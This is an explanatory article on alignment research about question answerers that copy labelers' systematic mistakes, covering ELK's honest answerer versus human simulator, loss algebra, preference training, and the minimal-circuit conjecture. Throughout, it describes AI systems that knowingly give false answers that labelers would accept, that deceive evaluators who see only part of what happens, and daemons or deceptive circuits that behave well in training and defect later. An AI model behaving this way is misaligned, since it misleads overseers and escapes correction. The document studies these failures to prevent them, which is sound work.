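# Why question answerers trained to minimize loss on fallible human labels copy the labelers' mistakes

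## Two ways to fit human answers

A question answerer is a machine-learning model that takes a question, usually with some material the question is about, and outputs an answer. Engineers commonly build one by training it to match people's answers to many questions. Some of those answers are wrong, and some of the errors follow a pattern. A model that has learned the pattern can match people more closely by repeating their errors than by answering correctly. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, have disagreed for about a decade over whether training would produce such a model and what could prevent it.

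### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's doors, locks and other machinery, and the owner watches through a camera. The system's central part is a predictor, which takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. Many of the sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow, so she can judge a plan only by its predicted video, and a plan that puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens produces a good video. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output to the predictor that answers questions in words, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

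The second output has to learn from examples. A labeler watches a clip and answers a yes-or-no question about it, and that answer is the label. The labeler may be one person or a process that involves people, such as a team that votes or an annotator with software to help. The training set consists of the clips, the questions and their labels.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Training consists of many small adjustments to the model, each meant to reduce the loss. Under a common choice of loss, the model gives a probability to each possible answer, and the loss on a question is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. If the label is "yes" and the model gave "yes" a probability of 99 percent, the loss is about 0.01. If it gave "yes" only 1 percent, the loss is about 4.6. The loss on the training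 set is the average of these losses. The calculation doesn't include whether the diamond is actually there, so a label of "yes" is the target either way.

Once training ends, a neural network is what computer scientists call a circuit, a fixed network of elementary operations that computes an output from an input. A circuit's size is the number of operations it contains. For example, a circuit can check whether exactly one of two switches is on with four operations: an OR of the two switches, an AND of the two switches, a NOT applied to that AND, and a final AND that combines the OR and NOT results. A larger circuit could compute the same thing using more operations than necessary. A neural network's operations are mostly multiplications and additions, and a large model has billions of them.

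The vault's predictor must also contain a world model, the part of a system that represents what is happening and predicts what will happen. Suppose a thief is about to hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. If the predictor correctly outputs that the camera will keep showing a diamond, and does so by working out what the thief will do, then its calculation includes the photograph. In that sense the model contains information about the theft, but that information may be hard to extract. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) gives a more everyday example. A model that predicts well what Alice will say next may contain a detailed representation of her thoughts and still be unable to answer a direct question about what she is thinking.

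### The honest answerer and the labeler-predictor

The second output could turn the world model into answers in two different ways. An honest answerer reports what the world model implies, such as where the diamond is. A labeler-predictor works out what the labeler would say on seeing the clip, and says that. Christiano's 2021 posts call these the "intended model" and the "instrumental model", the latter because it gives right answers only as a means to a low loss. *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls them the "direct translator" and the "human simulator".

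The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) compared the two on the diamond question, once with the diamond safe and once with a hacked camera. The table below adds a third case, a theft in plain view, and assumes that the model's internal representation of the vault is correct in every row.

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Label | Honest answerer | Labeler-predictor |
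|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | A diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training set contains only clips like those in the top two rows, the two answerers give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ when something deceives the labeler. The owner most needs to hear about those clips, since she can see a theft in plain view for herself.

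Christiano's follow-up post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, puts the contrast into formulas. A person's world model has three ingredients here: a set of possible histories s, a probability distribution P that rates how likely each history is, and a function O that gives what the camera would show in each. The AI has its own versions, s′, P′ and O′. For a question q and a video ω,

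HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

P(s | O(s) = ω) represents the person's beliefs after she rules out every history that would not have produced the video. "Answer" takes beliefs expressed in the person's terms and returns the reply to a question. The second line adds c, which translates the AI's description of the world into the person's. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the AI might record what is at each point in space, while the owner thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translation then finds the point where the diamond is and picks the owner's phrase for that location.

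Both formulas start from the same video but give different answers because the two sets of beliefs differ. A hacked camera may be easy to detect under P′ and invisible under P. In Christiano's example, the translation c maps a real cat in the room to "real cat" and a camera hacked to show a cat to "hacked camera". The roundabout route, in which the AI works out what the camera shows and then reasons from there as the person would, maps both to "real cat". The first formula slightly overstates the labeler's ability, because it assumes she reasons perfectly from what she sees. Real labelers also get tired and overlook things, and a labeler-predictor with a good enough model of people would reproduce those mistakes too.

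An honest answerer can be wrong. Suppose a room holds four chairs, one behind a pillar, and the labeler counts three. If the model's picture of the room also has three chairs, the honest answer is "three", and the wrong label doesn't distinguish the two answerers. Labels distinguish them only when the model has a better picture than the labeler and can also predict the labeler's answer.

Honesty is hard to define in general. For example, "Nobody entered the building" might be a fair answer from someone who means that nobody entered without permission. Christiano and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by counting only blatant failures, in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. A model that predicts a convincing fake will be on the pedestal, but answers that the diamond is still there, meets all three conditions.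 The restriction barely weakens their argument, because a labeler-predictor gives wrong answers to plain questions as readily as to subtle ones.

### Slips and systematic mistakes

Suppose the labeler accidentally presses "yes" instead of "no" on one clip in every five hundred. Nothing about the clip or the question predicts when this will happen, so the mistake is random. A model could reproduce it only by memorizing that particular clip, which would not help with other clips. Now suppose the labeler answers "yes" whenever there is a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. This mistake is systematic, meaning that a model can predict the wrong label from the question and its context. A model that has learned enough about photographs and people can predict it in new clips.

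In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives two examples that show how the boundary between random and systematic mistakes can blur. To teach an AI what a strawberry is, one person puts objects in front of a webcam and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. Some strawberry-shaped fakes fool her, and similar fakes would fool her again, so those labels are systematic mistakes. Another time, she slips on a banana peel and presses the button when the object is a scarf. This mistake looks purely accidental, but Yudkowsky observes that a learner that aims only to predict the button would have to take account of banana peels on the control-room floor. Whether a mistake is random therefore depends on what information the model has. The vault's model receives video of the vault but not of the labeler's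 desk, so a mistyped answer is random for it, while a mistake caused by a photograph in front of the lens is not.

### How the debate arose

The strawberry page dates from September 2016 and already contains the central claim that, for a sufficiently intelligent learner, the best predictor of the labels will always model the person who gives them. Christiano reached the same worry by thinking about practical training. In 2021 he wrote a series of posts about an AI that learns to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 into the owner's account. Its makers train it to answer using only questions that people can answer reliably, which Christiano called the naive training strategy. The hope is that honest answering is natural for a model to learn, so that a model that buys a stock because it expects a merger will mention the merger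 when asked. His fear was that predicting people's answers is just as natural, especially for a model whose job already involves predicting people.

Rohin Shah, who summarized the posts in his Alignment Newsletter that year, described the hopeful view as common among machine-learning researchers and listed three reasons to doubt it. First, the labels may contain mistakes, and then the labeler-predictor can reach a lower loss than the honest answerer. Second, a model that already predicts people needs little extra machinery to predict their answers. Third, a model may translate its own concepts into human ones through what a person would observe, as in the cat example. Only the first reason affects which answerer fits the training set better. The other two apply even when the labels are flawless, where both answerers fit equally well and some other feature of training determines which one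 it produces.

Evan Hubinger, who worked with Christiano on these ideas, then wrote *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which identifies many problems with a remedy Christiano had proposed and suggests patches for some of them. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, published *Eliciting latent knowledge*. It describes the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, called ELK after the paper's title. Early the next year the center offered prizes for solutions, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000.

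Christiano and colleagues give mistaken labels less weight than Yudkowsky does. They leave such labels to an appendix because they think there are many promising ways to remove or tolerate them, and that a model might become a labeler-predictor even with perfect data. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a later reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that real data will be imperfect, so training will favor models that predict the process that produces their losses.

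There are four competing views on what follows. Yudkowsky and Christiano argue that the model that best fits the labels copies the labelers' mistakes, because it lowers its loss by reproducing any errors it can predict. An older hope is that small or fast circuits are safe. In 2018, Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem would contain no agent pursuing its own ends. If so, favoring small or fast models in training might keep out deceptive ones.

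Other researchers doubt that ordinary training reaches the best fit. A network learns from a limited number of examples for a limited time, so it may learn the broad truth in the labels without learning the labeler's blind spots. Those who would rather work on the labels think people can make them accurate enough that too few mistakes remain for copying the labeler to fit better than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues lean towards this view. They add that a training method that favored the honest answerer under perfect labels would still favor it under some small amount of error, though they could not yet say how small.

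## The argument that the best fit copies the mistakes

Christiano and colleagues call the labeler-predictor "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", because the engineers produced the labels by asking a person. A model that predicts the labeler therefore fits the labels by construction, while an honest answerer fits them only where the labeler is right. Christiano and colleagues write that if the labeler ever makes a mistake, training will favor the labeler-predictor, which copies it. Their appendix on data errors narrows this claim to systematic errors.

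Christiano's own version of the argument, also from 2021, depends on the amount of data. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some models rather than others that fit the data equally well, and a good one might favor the honest answerer. But the strength of that bias is fixed, while the labeler-predictor's advantage in fitting the labels grows with each new systematic mistake. Christiano concluded that if engineers keep collecting labels, occasionally get some wrong, and take no special steps to handle the errors, training will converge on the labeler-predictor however good the bias is.

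Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion by tracing the chain of causes in his strawberry example, from the farm that grew the fruit to the person who presses the button. A concept from early in the chain, such as "is a strawberry", can't account for anything that goes wrong later. A concept from the end, such as "makes her press the button", also covers the earlier steps, because real strawberries are among the things that make her press it. The later concept therefore fits the labels at least as well, and better whenever something goes wrong in between.

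Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point more strongly. People who rate answers make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictive explanation of their ratings must predict the errors too. He presents this as a fact about the environment that holds whatever system does the learning. A few lines of algebra are enough to check that claim for the usual measures of loss.

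### What minimizes the loss

Let x stand for a question together with its context, such as a video, and let y stand for a possible answer. Write p(y|x) for the chance that the label on x will be y. If engineers pick labelers at random from a pool, this is the share of the pool who would answer y. Write q(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to y. When the label turns out to be y, the loss is −ln q(y|x), so the average over all the labels that might come back is

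expected loss at x = −Σ p(y|x) ln q(y|x)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Subtracting Σ p ln p and adding it back splits this into two parts:

expected loss at x = −Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) + Σ p(y|x) ln [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

The first sum is the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are even to someone who knows p exactly. Training can't reduce it because it doesn't contain q. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the labelers' distribution.

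The gap is never negative. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only when t is 1. Setting t = q/p gives

Σ p ln (q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) ≤ 0

because the p's add up to 1 and the q's add up to at most 1. The left-hand side is the gap with its sign reversed, so the gap is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q matches p on every answer. The lowest expected loss therefore belongs to the model that reproduces the labelers' distribution. The correct answer doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation.

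*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) uses an example in which labelers split 60, 30 and 10 percent among three possible answers. A model that reproduces those shares has an expected loss of 0.90, which is the entropy of the shares. If the correct answer is the one that 30 percent of the labelers gave, an honest answerer that puts 98 percent on it and 1 percent on each of the others has an expected loss of 3.23. Even an uninformed model that gives each answer a third does better than the honest one, with an expected loss of 1.10.

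Engineers often measure a model by the fraction of its answers that differ from the labels. If the model gives a single answer a, the chance of a mismatch is 1 − p(a|x). That chance is smallest when a is the most common label, whether or not that label is correct.

Most training sets contain only one label per question, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) proved in *Same Target, Different Basins* that training on one randomly drawn label has the same expected loss as training on the full distribution. A network computes a raw score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. They also showed that the loss changes with each score at an average rate of q − p, where q is the model's probability for that answer and p is the labelers' probability of giving it. Training therefore raises the score of any answer that labelers give more often than the model predicts, and lowers the score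 of any answer that they give less often. These changes average to zero only when the two distributions match.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh then tested this on 10,000 small photographs for which many people had each named the object shown. They trained some networks on all the human answers for each picture and others on one answer per picture, drawn again on each pass through the data. The two groups had average losses of 0.510 and 0.505 against the distribution of human answers on pictures held out of training, a difference well within chance.

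### Ten thousand questions about chairs

In another version of the four-chair example, adapted from Christiano, the model knows about the hidden chair because earlier footage shows someone carrying it behind the pillar. The labelers don't make the connection, so they all answer "three". Having a second labeler check the answer doesn't help, because that labeler makes the same mistake.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 questions. In 100 of them, a chair is hidden in this way. In another 100, the labeler knew the right answer but pressed the wrong key, for no reason that appears in the video. The other 9,800 labels are correct.

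| Questions | Number | Label | Honest answerer | Labeler-predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 9,800 | Correct | Matches | Matches |
| Hidden chair | 100 | "Three" | "Four", no match | "Three", matches |
| Random slip | 100 | Wrong | Correct, no match | Correct, no match |
| Matches with the labels | | | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| Answers that are true | | | 10,000 | 9,900 |

The labeler-predictor gains nothing from the slips, because even when a labeler might press the wrong key, the model's best guess is still the answer she meant to give. It agrees with the labels more often than the other model entirely because of the hidden chairs. An engineer who compared the two models only by their agreement with the labels would pick the labeler-predictor, though it is less accurate.

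In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in a real benchmark for word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary sense of a word a sentence uses. The best models now score about 95 percent on this task. The researchers write that a model that "misses" a mislabeled item "is penalized for being right". They asked three lexicographers to review the items that a panel of models had flagged as suspicious, then changed 211 labels and removed 56 questions that had no good answer. Their example comes from scoring finished models, but a training loss also penalizes a model for giving the right answer when the label is wrong.

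Comparing the two models' losses shows how much the hidden chairs matter. For simplicity, suppose every question has two possible answers and both models put 99 percent on the one they choose. The loss on a question is then 0.01 if the model's choice matches the label and 4.6 if it doesn't. Over the 10,000 questions, the honest answerer's average loss is 0.102 and the labeler-predictor's is 0.056.

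The honest answerer could lower its average loss slightly, to 0.098, by hedging and putting 98 percent on each answer, which is how often it agrees with the labels. It would then understate its confidence, and its loss would still be 0.042 higher than that of the model that predicts the labeler. Hedging only on scenes with hidden chairs would help much more, but a model that did that would already be predicting the labeler.

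A difference of 0.042 per question is small, and Christiano's point about data explains why it can still decide the outcome. Treat the two answerers as rival hypotheses about where the labels come from. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the labeler-predictor after n questions are

odds after = odds before × e^(0.042n)

The starting odds represent the inductive bias. If they favor the honest answerer by a factor of e^1000, a number with more than 400 digits, the odds become even after about 24,000 questions. After that, the labeler-predictor's advantage grows without limit. With a lower rate of hidden chairs, the odds would take more questions to become even, but they still would.

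This calculation assumes that the head start stays fixed as the data grow. If engineers add a penalty on size or slowness to the average loss, the penalty keeps the same weight however many questions there are, so more data would not outweigh it.

### When only some labelers are wrong

Usually only some of the labelers make a given mistake. Suppose 70 percent of labelers notice the chair in a particular scene and answer "four", while 30 percent miss it and answer "three". The model with the lowest expected loss gives the two answers those same probabilities. Its expected loss is 0.61, compared with 1.39 for an honest answerer that puts 99 percent on "four".

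The labeler-predictor still fits better, but its top answer is correct, so someone who reads only the top answer would see no difference between the models. However, it gives that answer a much lower probability than the evidence warrants. Once more than half the labelers miss the chair, its top answer changes to "three".

How far a mistake spreads therefore depends on why people make it, and on whether the model can see the reason. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapted a model that survey researchers use for errors in people's answers. A label in their account is the true value plus an error, and the error has three parts:

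error = β (the item) + ρ (the annotator) + σ (the moment)

The β part comes from the item itself, which may be ambiguous or hard to see, and one of their examples is a partly hidden object. Stable traits of the annotator, such as a lack of medical knowledge, make up ρ. Passing conditions such as tiredness make up σ, so the same person may label a claim true one day and false another. Chew and colleagues fitted an extended version to a dataset in which several annotators judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, and found evidence of every part.

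A labeler-predictor copies β errors outright, because the item is in its input, but it can't copy σ errors. Whether it copies ρ errors depends on what else the input includes. If the same 30 percent of labelers always miss hidden chairs, and the model doesn't know who is labeling, the best fit gives their answer, "three," a 30 percent probability. If each question comes with the labeler's name, the best fit answers "three" for those people and "four" for everyone else. More context about the labeler can therefore turn a mild loss of confidence into a definite wrong answer.

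Engineers who collect several labels per question often keep only the majority answer, which changes the distribution that the best fit copies. Mistakes that most labelers avoid become rarer, and mistakes that most labelers make become more common. If each of five labelers has an independent 30 percent chance of missing the chair, the majority misses it 16 percent of the time. If each has a 60 percent chance, the majority misses it 68 percent of the time.

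Singh and colleagues compared models trained on majority answers with models trained on everyone's answers, using three sets of human judgments about sentences, politeness and pictures. Training on everyone's answers shrank the gap between the models' distribution of answers and the annotators' by 32 percent on average, and made the models' uncertainty follow the annotators' disagreement more closely. The researchers regard this as a success, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a request is polite. But the same training would also reproduce disagreement that arises because some annotators miss something.

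### What the result depends on

The algebra above proves which answers have the lowest expected loss on the questions that training covers, for every kind of model and labeler. It doesn't show how a model computes those answers, and it doesn't apply to questions that never come up in training. Concluding that training must produce a model that copies the mistakes requires several further assumptions.

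One is that the mistakes depend on something in the input. Much research on wrong labels has assumed otherwise, for instance that labelers confuse cats with dogs at a fixed rate, whatever the picture. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes more recent work in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the picture as well as on its true category. To study mistakes that people really make, the paper used paid online workers to relabel two standard collections of small photographs. A hidden chair leads to a mistake of this kind, because the labeler's error depends on where the pillar stands.

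*Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) reports an experiment in which networks learned to outline heart structures in ultrasound images from examples marked up by experts. The researchers deliberately damaged some of the experts' outlines. When they chose which structures to damage at random, the networks' performance declined gradually and stayed fairly strong. Systematic damage caused a more pronounced decline, although the networks still did reasonably well when the damage left outlines incomplete. This is roughly what the theorem predicts, since random damage seldom changes the most common answer for a given kind of image, while systematic damage can.

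The argument also assumes that the network can represent the pattern in the mistakes and that training finds it. The minimizer in the theorem is the best of all possible functions, and a particular network may be too small to compute it or may stop improving before it gets there. Yudkowsky expects the problem only if the AI is smart enough to understand the later links in the chain. He warns that a weak system may fit the labels by looking at strawberries, because it knows nothing about the person pressing the button, and that a stronger version may later learn enough psychology to fit them better. The problem could therefore first appear only after the system has become powerful.

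There is some evidence that ordinary networks do absorb predictable errors. Philippov and colleagues used leading language models to relabel a standard collection of English text in which annotators had marked the sense of each word. They then retrained three older systems on the new labels, with their designs unchanged. All three improved by several points out of 100 on tests that hadn't been relabeled, so errors in the old labels had been hurting their performance. The gain could mean either that the systems had been copying particular mistakes or that they had simply learned less from muddled examples.

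The argument also makes an assumption about the amount of data. The theorem is about the expected loss, which is the average over every question and label that the process might produce. On a finite training set, a network can get a lower loss than either answerer by memorizing the labels. In the chair example, a network that memorized everything would match all 10,000 labels, including the mistaken ones.

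Memorization on this scale happens in practice. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) works with networks that had fitted 99 to 100 percent of the wrong labels in their training sets. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that the labels are correct, because a network that has memorized a wrong label predicts it confidently.

Memorized slips don't help on new questions and can do harm. In one test, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew each picture's label at random from the distribution of human labels and varied how many passes through the data they kept it before drawing another. The loss against the human distribution was 0.503 when they drew a new label on every pass and 0.669 when they kept each label for fifty passes. The networks trained on the fixed labels had learned those particular draws, and so matched the distribution less well.

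When new questions keep arriving, memorizing has no benefit, so the predictable mistakes are the only ones worth learning. Christiano's condition that engineers keep collecting labels matters for this reason, and also because more labels help overcome the inductive bias. Christiano and colleagues note that Yudkowsky's phrase "best possible classifier" could mean the best for the existing labels or the best for the labels that would come in if collection continued. The chair argument works on both readings, but only the second rules out a network that does best by memorizing.

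The argument also assumes that nothing else in training outweighs the labeler-predictor's better fit, as a penalty on size or slowness could. It further assumes that the mistakes stay in the data. If engineers found and corrected every mistake, the labels would be true, and the honest answerer would fit them as well as the labeler-predictor does.

### Why comparisons between answers carry the same mistakes

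When questions call for more than a yes or no, a labeler can word the same correct answer in several ways, such as "four", "4" or "There are four chairs, I think". Christiano and colleagues point out that any arbitrariness in how people answer puts the honest answerer at a disadvantage, just as a mistake does, because a model that predicts the labeler can also predict her wording.

Differences in phrasing can add a lot of loss. Suppose labelers always use one of eight phrasings, each equally often, while an honest answerer spreads its probability evenly over 64 acceptable phrasings that include those eight. The honest answerer's extra loss is ln 64 − ln 8, or about 2.1 per question, roughly fifty times the 0.042 that the hidden chairs caused. A model that took its facts from the world model and its phrasing from the labelers would avoid this extra loss, but not the loss from the chairs.

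Partly to avoid such problems, engineers often ask people to compare two answers instead of writing one. A common method fits a score r to each answer, so that the probability of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

and then trains the question answerer to produce high-scoring answers. Fitting the scores is again a matter of minimizing log loss against people's choices, so the derivation above applies unchanged. The best scores reproduce the share of labelers who prefer each answer. If a share s of them prefers "three" to "four", then

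r("three") − r("four") = ln [s / (1 − s)]

If 30 percent of labelers miss the chair behind the pillar, "three" scores 0.85 lower than "four", and a question answerer trained on the scores will say "four". If 70 percent miss it, "three" scores 0.85 higher, and the answerer will say "three". Comparing answers removes the loss that came from wording, because a labeler can judge that two phrasings are equally good, but a labeler who can't see the chair will still prefer the wrong count.

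*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models people who compare an AI's behavior while seeing only part of what happens, and proves that particular failures result. If evaluators don't see the whole environment, or don't fully understand it, a model can lie without being caught, and training on their comparisons can produce deception.

Training on people's comparisons of answers can also make matters worse. A model that imitates written answers repeats the labelers' mistakes about as often as they make them, while a model that maximizes a score moves toward the answers people rate most highly, including those they rate highly by mistake. *AGI Ruin* argues more generally that a concept that correctly predicts human ratings also predicts the higher ratings people give when they are fooled, and that a sufficiently capable system that maximizes those ratings will look for cases that fool people.

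Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only if the labeler finds it unambiguously worse than the alternative. This removes the penalty for arbitrary choices and close calls, but it still penalizes a correct answer when the labeler is confidently mistaken. A labeler who has counted the chairs twice and found three each time will be confident that the correct answer, "four", is worse.

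## The case that the smallest or fastest circuit would not deceive

Whatever the labels are, engineers can influence which question answerer they get from training by favoring some kinds of model over others. One long-standing proposal is to favor models that do little computation. It was first meant to address a more serious worry than copied mistakes, that training might produce a model with goals of its own.

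### An agent that predicts well as a means

In *Open question* (2018), Christiano imagined someone searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, then relying on it in the future. The search might turn up a "daemon", an agent that pursues its own ends and predicts well because it has realized that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, the daemon may stop predicting and produce outputs that serve its ends at the user's expense.

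Christiano believed that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. Because the method ignores running time, it can give a lot of weight to a short program that runs an enormous computation, and an agent might arise inside that computation. He traced the problem to "too much compute" and suspected that it would disappear if the search selected only for computational efficiency. To make the question precise, he turned to Boolean circuits, whose operations work on true-or-false values, and asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. His suspicion that it could not is the minimal-circuit conjecture.

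His argument is that a daemon wastes operations. It has to work out that it should predict well before it does so. If that reasoning always ends in "yes", a circuit with "yes" already wired in gives the same outputs and is smaller. It is also safer, because it can no longer decide to do anything else. In the simplest case a daemon computes

output(x) = P(x) if G(x) is true, and D(x) otherwise

Here P makes the prediction, G determines whether the daemon cooperates, and D is what the daemon does when it defects. If G is true on every input that the problem covers, P alone solves the problem just as well. Removing G, D and the operations that select between P and D makes the circuit smaller, so no smallest circuit has this form.

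This proof works only if P can run without the parts that are removed. Christiano's more general version of the intuition is that the daemon must do some real work to solve the problem, so it contains a circuit that does only that work. Choosing the smallest circuit amounts to considering every way of extracting that part.

He listed two difficulties. The first was that nobody had a clear definition of "daemon" or "optimization", though he expected work on the problem to produce better concepts. The second was that the parts of the computation might be tangled together, in the extreme case by cryptographic scrambling. No efficient procedure could then turn such a daemon into a smaller circuit, which would rule out the most natural kind of proof. But as one reader pointed out, the conjecture only requires that a smaller circuit exist, and one might exist even if no efficient procedure can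 find it.

Christiano also thought the question mattered little in itself, because realistic training strongly favors simple models. Neural networks, for instance, reuse the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in many places, which shortens a model's description without reducing its computation. He recommended the problem because it resembles more important ones and because people have unusually strong intuitions about it.

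### Upstream and downstream daemons

The computer engineer Wei Dai answered with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, but people don't choose what to do by reasoning from that aim. They want things like tasty food and friends, which tended to lead to descendants in their ancestors' environment. Dai suggested that the smallest circuit able to match humans at reproducing would also pursue such things directly, because working out each action from the final aim takes more computation. In a new environment, it would keep pursuing them even if they no longer led to descendants.

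Christiano agreed that the point was important and distinguished two kinds of daemon. If the trainers want X, an upstream daemon pursues something that leads to X in training, as a taste for food led to descendants in evolution. A downstream daemon pursues something that X leads to, such as its own survival, and produces X as a means to it. The argument from size applies only to downstream daemons, because upstream daemons don't use operations to work out that they should produce X.

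He thought upstream daemons were much more likely but easier to deal with. Testers can try the model in a broad range of situations and find where its aim differs from theirs. A downstream daemon is harder to catch because it looks for the first chance to defect unnoticed. He added that people usually picture a daemon starting out upstream and becoming downstream as it grows more capable.

### A smallest circuit that deceives

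In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger tried to settle whether minimal circuits can be deceptive, meaning that they behave well in training only so that the training process will select them. He saw that favoring fast circuits might help, because a deceptive model has to check whether training is over, and the check takes time.

Hubinger countered that a quick search rarely finds the solution that runs fastest. A programmer with ten minutes to write a sorting routine will write the first one that works, even if it runs slowly. In the same way, the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks might work by searching for a method and then running whatever it finds. Such a search would favor methods that are easy to find, and he expected those to be simple. He also thought that the simplest programs able to solve a hard task would probably be powerful optimizers with the wrong goals.

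The proof defines a task T in the standard way, as a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probability of starting in each, rules for what happens next, and rewards. A policy π picks an action in every situation, and V_T(π) is the average total reward it earns on T. A policy counts as deceptive if it behaves deceptively in at least one situation. The construction has five steps.

1. Take a set of N tasks, such as "classify this image according to this training data". Let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average reward over the set is at least some threshold B, and assume that it works by searching for a policy and running it.
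2. Assume that on one of these tasks, T_bad, the policy that π_learn finds is deceptive.
3. Merge all the tasks into one large task T*. Every situation keeps its own actions, rules and rewards, and no action leads from one original task to another. A random draw, with equal chances, decides which task the policy starts in.
4. The average reward on the merged task is then V_T*(π) = (1/N) Σ V_T(π), where the sum runs over the original tasks. A policy therefore reaches B on T* exactly when it averages at least B over the separate tasks.
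5. The smallest circuit that reaches B on T* is therefore π_learn. The situations in T* include those of T_bad, where π_learn behaves deceptively, so the smallest circuit for T* is deceptive.

One reader objected that the proof uses no property of deception, so the same steps work for any other property. For example, they show that if π_learn ever prints the number seven on one of the tasks, the smallest circuit for T* prints a seven too. The steps don't use the assumption that π_learn searches, either. The converse of the result is also true, since a single task is a set with one member, so the construction proves that two open questions are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than his use of it, and replied that he included the story about search to make the two assumptions plausible. The case against the conjecture therefore depends on steps 1 and 2, for which he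 had arguments but no proofs.

Shah disputed step 1. He argued that people use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write the program directly, but that the direct program would be faster if they could find it. If a daemon's deliberation can be removed, then by the same reasoning the search can be removed too, leaving only its result. Hubinger replied that hard-coded solutions take more room as tasks are added, while a learning algorithm has a fixed size. A circuit's size includes every stored solution, even those a given input doesn't need. If each solution takes 10,000 operations and the learner takes ten billion, the learner is smaller once there are more than a million tasks. Shah accepted that a plain lookup table would lose, but he still expected the winner to be a combination of good shortcuts and not a search.

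Hubinger noted that the smallest circuit in his example honestly searches for a policy that solves the problem, and that the trouble comes from the policy it finds. His example might fail if smallest circuits could be made to search only among smallest circuits. He called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and left it open.

A researcher whom Hubinger mentored spent the summer of 2022 on this problem, and almost nothing worked. One idea was to forbid any operation from sending its output to more than one place, so that each part of a smallest circuit would also be as small as possible. The ban makes even the circuit for adding two binary digits larger. That sum needs one output for "exactly one digit is 1" and another for "both are". The circuit for two switches in the first section already computes "both" in order to compute "exactly one", so four operations are enough for the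 two outputs. Under the ban, the circuit has to compute "both" twice and needs five operations. The researcher expected that larger circuits under this rule would hardly generalize.

In 2021 Christiano gave a reason not to abandon the approach of favoring fast models. He supposed that a search under a heavy penalty on computation never produces deceptive models and performs as well as ordinary search. A model found by this safe search might still run an unsafe search of its own, for instance to find a way to forecast a distant event. The people judging the forecast can't wait for the event to check it, so they have to judge how the model arrived at it. If they understand why safe search is better, they will trust forecasts that come from safe searches more, and their judgments will train the model to search safely. Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether a speed preference could work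 at every level, but plausible enough that Hubinger's example shouldn't deter people from trying.

### Problems that already contain an agent

Other readers tried to refute the conjecture with problems that involve predicting an agent. One built a counterexample from Christiano's question of whether the smallest circuit that predicts his own behavior could be a daemon. The circuit has to predict what Christiano will say after n steps of thought, where n can be any number up to k. The obvious design chains together k copies of a one-step simulation of him and adds a selector that picks the nth result. Leaving out the selector and always taking the last result makes the circuit smaller, but would normally give wrong answers when n is less than k. But if Christiano resolves never to change his answer after the first step on any question that might come up in training, the smaller circuit predicts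 perfectly in training. When the simulated Christiano recognizes that a question comes from outside training, he can use the extra steps to scheme.

The reply was that under this resolution a single one-step simulation is even smaller and just as accurate. That defeats the example as it stands, but not a variant in which some training questions need all k steps, and the reader's general claim was about such problems. If only some inputs require simulating an agent, the agent can pass the others through unchanged until it sees an opportunity.

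In another counterexample, a circuit learns to predict an opponent's moves in a game, so it contains a model of someone who wants to beat its owner. The owner arguably asked for that, but suppose the opponent knows that the later games will differ from the training games. In training, the opponent plays as a different agent would, one that tries to draw the owner into a strategy with a devastating counter. The smallest circuit that predicts the training moves contains that agent, and the owner wins in training but loses in the later games.

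A more abstract example shows that the conjecture needs restricting. The smallest circuit that receives a description of any computer program and outputs the first steps of running it will simulate a scheming person when given a program that simulates one.

Christiano accepted that the conjecture would need to assume the problem is "generic", meaning roughly that it has no agent built into it. The restricted conjecture is that selecting for small size doesn't add an agent that the problem didn't already contain. It doesn't cover questions about a world with people in it, because a model may have to predict people to answer them well.

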